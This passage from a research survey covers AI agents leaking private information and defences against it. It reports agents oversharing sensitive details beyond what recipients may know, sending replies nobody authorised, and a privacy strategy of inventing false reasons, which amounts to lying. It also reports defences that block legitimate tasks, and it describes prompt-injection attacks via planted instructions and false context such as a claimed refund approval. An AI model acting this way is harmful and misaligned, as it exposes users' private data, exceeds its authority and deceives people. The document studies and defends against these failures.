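### Models released since

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents used tools to work through 936 tasks in 11 simulated applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager an update on job candidates. GPT-6 Astra found a note about a candidate's criminal record and put it in the email, although the manager was entitled only to the candidates' status and qualifications.

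Across 12 combinations of model and framework, leakage ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. All 12 completed at least 93% of the tasks. The framework also affected leakage, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework. A company therefore can't assume that a model's leakage rate in one framework will hold in another.

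The study's design also inflates these rates. Guo and colleagues rewrote the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked information. This selection may be a little unfair to GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the same company and may have similar weaknesses.

A third test shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, built PrivacyBench, which has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks. They put tempting private facts near useful ones but did not require that an agent had already leaked them. Several models appear in more than one of the three tests:

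| Model | AgentCIBench: scenarios with a leak | AgentCIScope: tasks with a leak | PrivacyBench: tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 79.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | 94.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.2% | Not tested | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | Not tested | 16.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are 80 points apart on AgentCIBench but level on PrivacyBench, so even their ranking depends on the test. Gemini models wrote the PrivacyBench scenarios and judged the results, which may have helped the Gemini agents. Still, privacy failures in about one task in ten are frequent for an assistant that handles dozens of messages a day.

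Agents also leaked some kinds of information far more than others. Averaged over the 12 combinations in AgentCIScope, they leaked 84.7% of the protected personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 17.1% of the credit-card details. They were also more careful with medical records, and the Claude and GPT-6 agents protected passwords fairly well. Models seem to recognise information that is sensitive almost everywhere, but to struggle with information that is sensitive only in certain settings. Some labels are debatable, however. When a person checked 50 tasks, one disagreement was over whether hotel staff may know a guest's preferences.

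### Repeated chances to leak

Guo and colleagues ran every task five times. Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run and in 46.0% on at least one of the five. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak on each run, 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once (1 − 0.675⁵). The leaks must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks where the agent leaks repeatedly.

An agent is more likely to leak information over a series of different tasks than in a single task. In PrivacyBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 89.5% of individual tasks without a leak, but only 52.9% of whole sequences. This is close to the 51% (0.895⁶) expected over six tasks if leaks were independent.

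Persistent memory adds further chances, because the same private facts are in the context window for every task. The CIMemories test gives a model the remembered details of an invented person, 147 on average, and asks it to write to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. A detail can be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another. Mireshghallah and colleagues count a detail as violated if the model ever reveals it in a task where it should not. If the chance of revealing it is p each time, the chance of at least one violation in n attempts is:

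1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Ana's assistant remembers her illness and has a 1% chance of mentioning it in each message to her manager, Ben. Over 40 messages, the chance that Ben finds out is 33%.

For GPT-5, the share of violated details rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the model wrote five versions of each message. With five versions, other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. The five-version figures are worst cases, and a user who sends only one version of each message would see fewer violations. GPT-4o's rate was low, but it included only 44% of the details that recipients needed.

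GPT-5 usually chose the right subject but shared unnecessary details about it. When writing to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial details and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. A rule that allowed or blocked all financial information could not separate the two.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can weaken a model's contextual privacy. In its example, a model fine-tuned to be helpful mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work should therefore test it again.

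The recipient can also ask follow-up questions. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated recipient ask two natural ones, then checked whether another model could work out the exact private detail. The questions raised that model's success rate by 8.3 percentage points when the agent had left the detail out, and by 11.8 points when it had used something vaguer. If the assistant tells Ben only that Ana has "a personal matter", Ben may well ask what it is, and the assistant may tell him.

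The most robust strategy in that test was to make up a different reason, which limited the rise to 3.9 points. Xiao and colleagues call this pseudonymisation, but giving one's manager a made-up reason would normally be called lying. Most employers would presumably not accept an assistant that does this, and Ana would have to keep what she says later consistent with the false reason.

### Capability and restraint

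In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 125 simulated office tasks. Each task normally included four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. LeadDev's press account, *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), describes an agent that negotiated a software renewal. The agent correctly told the vendor how much the company used the product, but also disclosed the contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would require more licences.

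The nine models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. They leaked significantly more in reports to superiors, such as Ana's status update, than in messages to subordinates. Leaks also increased when the user asked the agent to be thorough. When the user listed useful sources without checking them for private material, the violation rate nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed slightly less of what the recipient needed.

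Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 conveyed more of the necessary information and leaked more of the sensitive information. They suggest that small models overlook secrets in long documents, and that large models give more weight to the user's request than to unstated norms. On PrivacyLens, however, Wang and colleagues found that leakage generally fell as models got larger, so LeadDev's summary of the first result, "More capability means more leakage", is too broad. The material in a CI-Work task is about ten times as long as in a PrivacyLens task, which gives a small model many more chances to miss something. This could explain the difference, though neither group tested it directly.

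The results of CI-Work and AgentCIBench agree more than their conclusions suggest. Across models, the correlation between conveying the necessary information and leaking was about 0.4 in CI-Work and 0.49 in AgentCIBench, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between agents. More successful agents may therefore leak somewhat more on average, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4.7.

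Part of the correlation is almost automatic, because an agent that writes very little can't leak much. In CI-Work, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate and conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed.

### Prompts and checklists

The easiest remedy is to change the agent's instructions. PrivacyChecker, by Wang and colleagues, has the model list every information flow in the task, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. The model then decides whether each flow is appropriate, gives a reason, and writes the message. Goel and Gurevych tried a shorter version, in which the agent names the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5 reason about the roles of sender and recipient, and Staab and colleagues told agents to preserve the user's privacy.

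| Instruction | Test | Leaks before and after | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and judge every flow | PrivacyLens, GPT-4o | 33.1% → 8.3% | Helpfulness 2.69 → 2.45 out of 3 |
| Name the recipient and norms | AgentCIBench, three models, attempted tasks | 51.7% → 16.2% | Completion 63.2% → 86.3% |
| Reason about roles | CI-Work, GPT-5 | 27.8% → 22.1% | Necessary items conveyed 93.0% → 84.9% |
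| Preserve privacy | PrivacyBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 13.7% | Utility 0.970 → 0.969 out of 1 |

Asking the model in general terms to protect privacy had little effect or made things worse, while making it consider a particular recipient helped in all three tests. The CI-Work instruction also made the model consider the recipient, but GPT-5 still leaked in more than a fifth of tasks. This may be because a checklist misses more when documents are long and contain many private items. The rise in task completion on AgentCIBench is encouraging, but some of it may come from one of the three models, GPT-5.4, refusing less often.

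PrivacyChecker was also less effective on more complicated tasks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports live tests in which OpenAI's o3 model used working tools. PrivacyChecker cut leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% with three.

Wang and colleagues reviewed the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 leaked despite the checklist. In 18, the model had identified the flow and wrongly judged it acceptable. In 11, it had correctly decided to withhold the information and then included it anyway. Better norms might help with the first group but not the second, because nothing made the model follow its own decision.

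### Training and forms

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues tried to train a model to judge what information it should disclose. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. They rewarded the model for completing the task with appropriate information and penalised it for disclosing anything inappropriate. The training set had only about 700 artificial examples, but the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens.

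Microsoft reports PrivacyLens results for four small models. After training, leakage fell from 50.3% to 33.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and its helpfulness rose slightly. Two other models improved by similar amounts, but leakage for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.2% to 18.5%. The training evidently generalizes, since its examples did not come from PrivacyLens. Yet the three models that improved still leaked in about a third of cases, more than GPT-4o did with PrivacyChecker.

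Another approach is to make the agent's decision easier. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) studied assistants that fill in forms using information about the user. According to Staab and colleagues, a second model approves each field before the assistant fills it in. On an absence form for Ana's employer, the model can decide separately about the return date and the diagnosis, and a reviewer can see exactly what it decided.

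Forms also resemble tool calls, which have named fields for the agent to fill. But one of those fields is often the body of an email, where the agent can write anything. A company could replace some emails with forms, such as a status report with fields for finished work, late work and the new date. The agent would have less reason to explain why something is late, unless the form had a box for comments.

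### Predicting what the recipient could infer

PrivacyFlow, the method that Staab and colleagues tested on PrivacyBench, tries to predict inferences, such as an illness from regular clinic appointments, before the agent acts:

1. The model rates the sensitivity of the data that the task requires and looks for information that would cross from one setting into another.
2. It writes a plan, noting where each piece of data came from, why somebody collected it, and what each recipient already knows.
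3. It combines what a recipient would receive with what they already know, and works out what new sensitive facts they could infer.
4. It checks every flow in the plan, including the inferred facts, against the norms of the original setting.
5. It approves the plan, blocks it, revises it to share less, or asks the user.

A separate instance of the model then carries out the approved plan. The third step is meant to prevent leaks like one in a pilot test of an ordinary agent. In that test, an agenda with the words "procedure deviations" and "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. A content filter would probably have let both phrases through.

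Across six models, PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of sequences without any leak rose from 37.8% to 68.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost little of its usefulness, but DeepSeek V3.2's usefulness score fell from 0.90 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staab and colleagues examined new task failures from Gemini 3.8 Flash and found that the agent had usually left out something the task needed. With that model, PrivacyFlow also took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens.

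Of 200 remaining leaks that were traced, 90% began in the first two steps, usually because the model had planned to share more than necessary or had misjudged how sensitive something was. The simulation in the third step can examine only information that the model has already noticed. The approved plan only guides the instance that carries it out, and no software stops that instance from sending something else.

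Agents score better when they can ask the user for approval, but their own judgement may not be any better. GPT-5.4 asked for approval in 89.4% of tasks. When Staab and colleagues counted approved requests as safe, the share of its sequences that passed on both privacy and usefulness rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. The user was another language model, which approved nearly every request. A real user who was asked that often might do the same.

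### When the agent has the context wrong

All these remedies depend on the model knowing who is asking, who will receive the answer and what the user has agreed to. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) identifies missing or ambiguous context as a major obstacle to good decisions about disclosure. For example, Ana's assistant may not know whether Ben has already heard about the illness.

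An attacker can also supply a false context on purpose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that prompt injection is best understood as a breach of contextual norms. In their account, an attacker misleads the agent about one of the five parameters, such as who sent a request or who authorised it. The agent may then apply a good norm to a situation that does not exist.

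Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval contains no suspicious instruction, and it may be true. If the agent always believes such claims, anyone can get a refund by making one, but if it never believes them, it will refuse people whose requests really were approved. They conclude that no fixed policy can stop every false context without also blocking some legitimate flows.

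Agents can exceed their permissions even when no one tries to deceive them. In one experiment, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, one of which mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in about half of the cases. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied in 85%, which suggests that learning to ignore suspicious wording does not teach a model what its user has authorised. In another experiment, agents treated permission for one information flow as permission for a second in the same message in up to 65% of cases. Ana's assistant would make this mistake if she allowed it to tell Ben about a day off and it also told him about the treatment.

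The impossibility argument is informal, and it applies to an agent that has no way to check what it reads. People have the same problem with forged letters, and organisations deal with it by keeping records. If the company stores approvals in a system that outsiders cannot write to, the agent can check there whether the refund was approved, whatever the email contains. But a model left to judge for itself whether to check may skip this step.

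## Experiments with enforcement outside the model

Several research groups have moved the check on what an agent sends into separate software, which runs whether or not the model invokes it. Their tests measure how many leaks or attacks this stops and how much it reduces the useful work the agent completes. The main results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

### FIDES under attack

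Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their label-tracking agent loop, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether planted instructions can take over an agent. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and Slack. The agents ran on GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack arrives through a field labelled as trusted. A company would not know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would mislabel some of them as trusted, which cannot happen in this test.

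Code handles the labels, variables and policy checks, while the model still chooses the tools, decides which variables to open and writes the text.

With GPT-4o and no checks, a basic agent carried out the attacker's task in 152 cases. FIDES without its policy checks still allowed 21, because nothing stopped the model from opening an untrusted variable and carrying on. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. That was also true of the basic agent when it had the same checks, so the policy is enough to stop these attacks. The variables matter because they let the agent do more work under the policy, as the completion rates without attacks show:

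| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, and 16 points more when both used o1. Travel was the exception because the checks rarely hindered the basic agent, as many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, while GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

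The variables themselves reduce task completion. Without any checks, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the basic agent's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1. The gap would probably be even smaller with current models.

Even a better model cannot recover all of the lost work, because the policy deliberately blocks banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

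One task succeeded even though the agent ignored the most useful evidence. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without opening the payment's untrusted description. The policy allowed the change because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision.

The result of zero attacks has little bearing on Ana's status update, because nobody planted instructions in her mailbox and AgentDojo does not measure accidental oversharing. The tests also left out the restricted answers, such as yes or no, that FIDES can request from its isolated model.

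*SPA*, published in August 2026, reports a larger loss on the same benchmark. The model writes a plan in advance, and if SPA's software rejects it, the request fails. Unlike FIDES, SPA allows no second attempt, because a model could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

No attack succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several connected requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Completion fell mainly because the checks rejected plans in which an important action depended on outside data. Legitimate work often requires such plans. For example, an agent can't pay an invoice without using the account number on it.

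### Choosing the data before the conversation

Someone who wants private information can also ask the agent for it and invent a reason. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early defence against this. Before the agent contacts anyone, one model selects the parts of the user's profile that the task needs. A second model, given only those parts, then handles the conversation with the outside party.

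Code keeps the two models apart, so nothing the outsider writes can influence the first model's selection. If the outsider asks for something the selection left out, the system can refer the request to the user.

The researchers tested this on invented profiles with 26 fields and on tasks such as booking a table or a doctor's appointment. An ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private data, but only 45% when attacked with a single misleading question. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. The first model still has to judge which fields to include, however, and an outsider may be able to obtain any that it includes by mistake.

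A profile with 26 named fields is also much more structured than a mailbox. For Ana's status update, the first model would have to read Dr Cole's email and the work emails, then pass on that the report is late without mentioning the illness. Agents got nearly the same decision wrong when they wrote the message themselves.

### Ownership labels and a compulsory check

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), lets the agent keep all the information and checks what it sends. In the running example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's psychiatric diagnoses, and Mark's former wife Emily wants to find out about them. FlowSeal works as follows:

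1. A store holds each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. The owner can register records by hand, or software can infer these details from email senders, contact lists and document permissions.
2. Software tracks which records the agent may have used.
3. An interceptor stops every tool call that writes or shares something. It lets the call through if the owner trusts the recipient and blocks it if the owner has blacklisted them.
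4. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records the recipient may not see. It answers only "safe" or "blocked", and the interceptor acts on the answer.
5. The agent can ask the owner to release particular records to a recipient. If the owner agrees, the software updates the labels.

The separate model never sees the conversation, so Emily's explanations cannot persuade it directly. The agent does not control whether the check runs.

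The researchers tried several existing attacks and three new ones that do not look like requests for information. The strongest baseline was a long prompt that told the agent to verify who was asking and wait for the owner's consent. An agent with this prompt leaked 1.9% and 3.0% of the sensitive items under two older attacks. Under the new attacks it leaked 43.8% to 75.6%, because it often did not treat these requests as covered by its instructions.

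FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items across all eight attacks when the agent used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025. With two other models, leakage in one of the new attacks was 0.6% and 1.9%, so the result does not seem to depend much on which model the agent uses.

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of a set of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-only defence. The other four defences completed between 25.1% and 60.7%. None of these tasks required protected information. In one, Emily asks for general advice on supporting Mark's mental health. The score therefore shows that FlowSeal seldom interferes with harmless messages, but it does not measure whether FlowSeal lets appropriate private information through.

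A separate test of appropriate sharing used legitimate requests that the owner would consent to if the agent asked. FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while the other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with about once for the others.

This is a serious weakness by the standard of contextual integrity, which is about allowing appropriate flows as well as preventing leaks. An assistant like this one might never ask Ana whether it can tell Ben why her report is late, even if she would be happy for him to know.

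The researchers also ran a small test on working Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented data. Under one of the new attacks, the agent leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items with PrivacyChecker, the checklist by Wang and colleagues, and none with FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker only advises the agent, which can still write sensitive items to the Notion page. The test counted a leak only if the fact appeared word for word on that page, so FlowSeal may have let paraphrased facts through.

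### The judgement inside FlowSeal

The paper proves that no protected record can reach an unapproved recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe". To see how much depends on that exception, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the system and repeated one of the new attacks:

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
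| Checker replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |

In the "always block" version, which shows the effect of strict labels without a judge, the agent could not complete a single task because every recipient was unknown to the software and the owners ignored requests for consent. All of FlowSeal's usefulness in this test therefore depends on a model correctly classifying harmless messages. "Always block" also leaked slightly more than the complete system, presumably because of chance or scoring errors, so a one-point difference means little.

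*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that agents sometimes need to release selected sensitive information, but says that a policy should authorise each exception and software should enforce that policy at run time. FlowSeal meets the second requirement because code determines when the checker runs, which records it receives and what happens after its answer. In the PrivacyChecker experiments, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes decided to withhold a fact and then included it anyway, a mistake that FlowSeal's interceptor prevents. But if the owner has neither approved nor blacklisted the recipient, the decision to release a message is still a model's judgement of what the text reveals.

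The checker's main weakness is that it can miss a sensitive value that the agent has reworded or placed inside a longer sentence. It also sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a record by name. It can't protect information that nobody has registered, and in one test the agent released a health detail that was missing from the store. Because the checker examines each output separately, it may also miss a fact that becomes clear only from several messages together.

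The paper also argues, without having tested FIDES, that requests like these would get past it because it leaves enforcement to the model. That appears to be a mistake, since FIDES checks every tool call in ordinary code. If the diagnosis carried a label that excluded Emily, FIDES would block any message to her written from it, even if her request looked innocent. It would also block the general advice if the diagnosis was in the context window when the agent wrote it.

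FlowSeal's extra model calls are fairly cheap. A run with FlowSeal cost about 11 cents, compared with 9 cents without any defence, and took 37% longer.

### Tracing a flow afterwards

Strict labels show that a source may have affected an output, but not whether it did. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches the logs of finished runs for evidence of an effect. It first builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and retrieved. It then compares the content of each sensitive action, such as sending an email, with earlier sources, looking for copied text or similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way if the source had contained something neutral.

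The researchers compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, a source really was meant to affect the sensitive action. The two systems found these shares of the real flows:

| Evidence of the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 100% | 75% |
| Similar meaning, including 30 flows between sessions or agents | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
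| A small part of a long source | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| An effect on the agent's choice of action | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 200 | 93.5% | 54.0% |

NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in 16 of the 200 scenarios without a real flow, while FIDES did so in 106. FIDES flagged 54% of the real flows and 53% of the scenarios without one, which is hardly better than chance.

The low score for paraphrases is surprising, because strict label tracking does not analyze the text, so rewording should make no difference. Cai and colleagues say that FIDES can flag their leading example of a paraphrase, but they object that it would also flag harmless research that used the same tools.

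The FIDES version in this test flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, perhaps because the researchers had not connected it properly. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. On the other 16, it found 108 of 160 real flows, or 68%. The comparison is better evidence that strict tracking raises many false alarms than that it misses paraphrases.

The criticism about memory is stronger. In one scenario, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later. If the forecast's label is lost when the first session ends, the tracker has no record that the agent's notes are confidential. SPA avoids this by storing labels with the data, as Flowsh does with files. SPA's planner receives only a description of each stored result, and the plan retrieves the value with its original label when it runs. When a later request needed a stored result that was available,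 SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the label checks on and 95.4% with them off.

NeuroTaint detects leaks after they have happened and does not block them. Its analysis adds only a quarter of a second per run on average, and the agent never has to wait for it. If it finds Omar's password in a tracked file, Omar can still replace the password, but if it finds Ana's illness in the update, Ben already knows about the illness and that can't be undone.

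A blocking system with NeuroTaint's rate of false alarms would also interrupt about one harmless action in twelve.

NeuroTaint can correctly flag a flow that is appropriate, such as a good status update that depends on the week's emails, so somebody still has to decide whether each flagged flow was appropriate. The researchers had other models make this decision for the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 89.5% of all the unsafe flows in the benchmark without a false alarm, and GPT-4.1 mini caught 63.0%.

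### A password the agent never holds

The systems described so far try to control information that the agent already has or can request. For a password, it is simpler never to give it to the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests a vault that does this. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault.

The agent chooses a connection by name, such as "GitHub", and sends its request without a key. Trusted software outside the agent's environment adds the key, but only if the request is going to the address set for that connection. No model has to recognise the key or decide where it may be sent.

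On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran a fixed set of 16 probes from inside the agent's environment, and all gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the program that sent it had no key. The probes found no key in the program's settings or in 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that send back a copy of whatever they receive, and the copies contained no key.

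A second connection failed because the vault put the key in the request's header and the economic data service required it in the web address. The service rejected the request, and the key did not leak.

Sixteen probes are enough to show that the basic mechanism works, but too few to show how often it would fail. The researchers did not test redirects, let an agent under attack try to misuse a connection, or check how the vault stores its keys.

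Suppose Omar moves the database password from the settings file into such a vault. The coding agent can then write only a connection name into the test's configuration file, so the file doesn't reveal the password to people who read the repository. A saved command would also contain only that name, as with the variables in FIDES, but the vault doesn't need labels as FIDES does.

However, the vault in the test adds keys to web requests, but most databases have their own way of logging in. Kenney and colleagues did not test a database password, so Omar would need a vault that can also open database connections. Everyone who runs the test on another machine would need access to the vault too. If Omar leaves a copy of the password in the old settings file, the agent can still read it.

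The vault does not protect the data that the database returns. If the agent prints customer records while repairing the test, those records enter its context window and may end up in a tracked file. The agent can also delete a table without seeing the password if the account has permission. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. They estimate that the vault lowers the score for secrets in prompts from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

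A vault would not help Ana, whose assistant has to read her emails to summarise them.

### Leakage against task completion

The systems differ in what their code guarantees and in what they leave to a model:

| System | What the code guarantees | Measured leakage or attacks | Measured usefulness | What a model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | No tool call runs if its labels break the policy | No successful attacks | 50.0% of tasks, against 41.9% for a basic agent with the same checks | The plan, the tools and the text |
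| SPA | Only a plan that passes the label check runs | Attacks succeeded 0% and 0.2% of the time | 29.0% and 35.3% of tasks, against 53.0% and 62.5% without the checks | The plan |
| AirGapAgent | An outsider cannot influence which data the agent gets | 3% of private data under attack | Slightly lower than without it | Which data the task needs |
| FlowSeal | Every write or share passes through the interceptor | 0–3.3% of items | 72.4% of harmless tasks; 32.7% of items when the owner would consent | Whether a message reveals a protected record |
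| NeuroTaint | Nothing, as it only reports | Missed 6.5% of real flows | Wrongly flagged 8% of the other scenarios | Whether a source changed the agent's choice |
| Credential vault | The key goes only to the configured address | No leaks in 16 probes | One of two connections worked | Which connection to use, and what for |

These percentages cannot be compared directly because they measure different things. FIDES's zero refers to attacks that made the agent carry out an attacker's task. FlowSeal's figures are based on counts of pieces of private information, and its tests exclude prompt injection, which AgentDojo was built to measure. NeuroTaint's 6.5% is the share of flows that a detector missed, harmful or not.

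The usefulness figures are also hard to compare, because FlowSeal's 72.4% comes from tasks that require no protected information, while many AgentDojo tasks require untrusted data. The results depend on the model running the agents too. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran them in NeuroTaint's scenarios, the share of flows NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues think the stronger model blocked some attacks before any flow occurred.

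Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they show a clear trade-off between preventing leaks and completing tasks. Strict checks roughly halved the number of tasks that the basic agent completed on AgentDojo, and SPA lost nearly as large a share. FlowSeal kept most of its harmless tasks by letting a model make exceptions, but this let through a small number of leaks. It also did poorly when owners would have consented, which shows that a system can still be too cautious after it has largely stopped blocking harmless messages.

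Longer tasks may make the trade-off worse. In the simulation by Gregory and colleagues, adding tool calls to a task increased the avoidable loss of usefulness in networks where agents could not all communicate directly. The simulated tasks had at most 20 calls, while a coding agent can make hundreds.

A fair comparison would run all these systems on the same tasks with the same current model. It would count the forbidden items each system let through and the necessary items it held back. AgentCIBench already scores agents this way, but its published results cover only agents that decide for themselves what to share.

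## Where the norms and labels would come from

In the enforcement experiments, researchers wrote the labels themselves and knew which flows the tests would count as leaks. A company that installs similar software has no predefined list of which flows count as leaks. It can ask people what they find acceptable, adopt rules that lawmakers, courts or managers have already made, or let a language model write the labels.

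### Surveys that change one parameter at a time

Most people would struggle to list their privacy norms, but they can judge a particular case. Researchers therefore describe a flow in a sentence or short scenario, ask people whether it is acceptable, then change only one of the five flow parameters and ask again. If people accept a professor sending a student's grades to a teaching assistant but not to a parent, their judgment depends on the recipient.

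Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, used this method for university life. They combined all their senders, recipients, information types and conditions into about 28,000 possible questions, then used expert advice to reduce these to 1,411. The 451 respondents were American students or recent graduates aged 18 to 26. Each answered 88 or 89 questions with yes, no or "does not make sense", so about 30 people judged each flow.

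A majority gave the same answer, yes or no, to 68% of the questions. A two-thirds majority did so for 29%. On 36 questions, equal numbers said yes and no.

The researchers turned the approved flows into rules in Datalog, a logic language, and used a theorem prover to look for contradictions. When a simple majority was enough for approval, the 315 approved flows made it possible to get around the restrictions on 138 of the 1,096 flows that were not approved. For example, respondents let a professor share a test result with a teaching assistant but not with other students, although a teaching assistant may also be a student.

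Using the two-thirds threshold this time, the prover also found 59 kinds of chain in which permitted steps led to a forbidden result. For example, respondents approved of a teaching assistant reporting a struggling student's attendance to the professor, and of the professor reporting it to the head of department, but only 17% approved of the assistant reporting it to the head directly.

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues interpret this as a possible mismatch between the rules and what people expect. But respondents may have wanted the professor to decide whether the matter was serious enough to pass on, which is a kind of norm that Denning's lattice cannot express.

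Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, applied the method to household devices such as sleep monitors and security cameras. They had 3,840 flows after leaving out unlikely combinations, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate. The 1,731 American adults who passed an attention check rated flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

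Most average ratings were negative. The owner's consent was the only condition with a positive average for every recipient, from 0.58 to 1.38. Averages for advertising use ranged from −1.51 to −1.24. In an emergency, the average was positive for every recipient except government intelligence agencies. If people feel the same way about workplaces, a company could add an emergency exception that lets the assistant tell the colleague giving first aid which medicines Ana takes.

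The effect of one parameter also depended on the others. People minded less when a refrigerator reported eating habits (−0.35) than when any other device did (−0.73 to −0.53), so a rule based only on eating habits would not reflect this difference.

### Surveys about chatbots and agents

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 scenarios each, in which somebody shared their conversations with an outside organisation. Each scenario combined seven factors at random, and a statistical model separated their effects. Only procedural safeguards had a detectable effect: informing people or asking for their consent, making the conversations anonymous, and removing identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was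 research or advertising.

This is awkward for contextual integrity, under which the recipient should matter, as it did in the smart-home survey. Respondents may have objected to any sharing of their conversations, since the average appropriateness rating was only 37.6 out of 100. They may also have stopped noticing details after reading a dozen paragraphs that differed in seven places. The effects that did appear were small. Not telling people about the data collection lowered the rating by about 4 points, compared with a standard deviation of 31.

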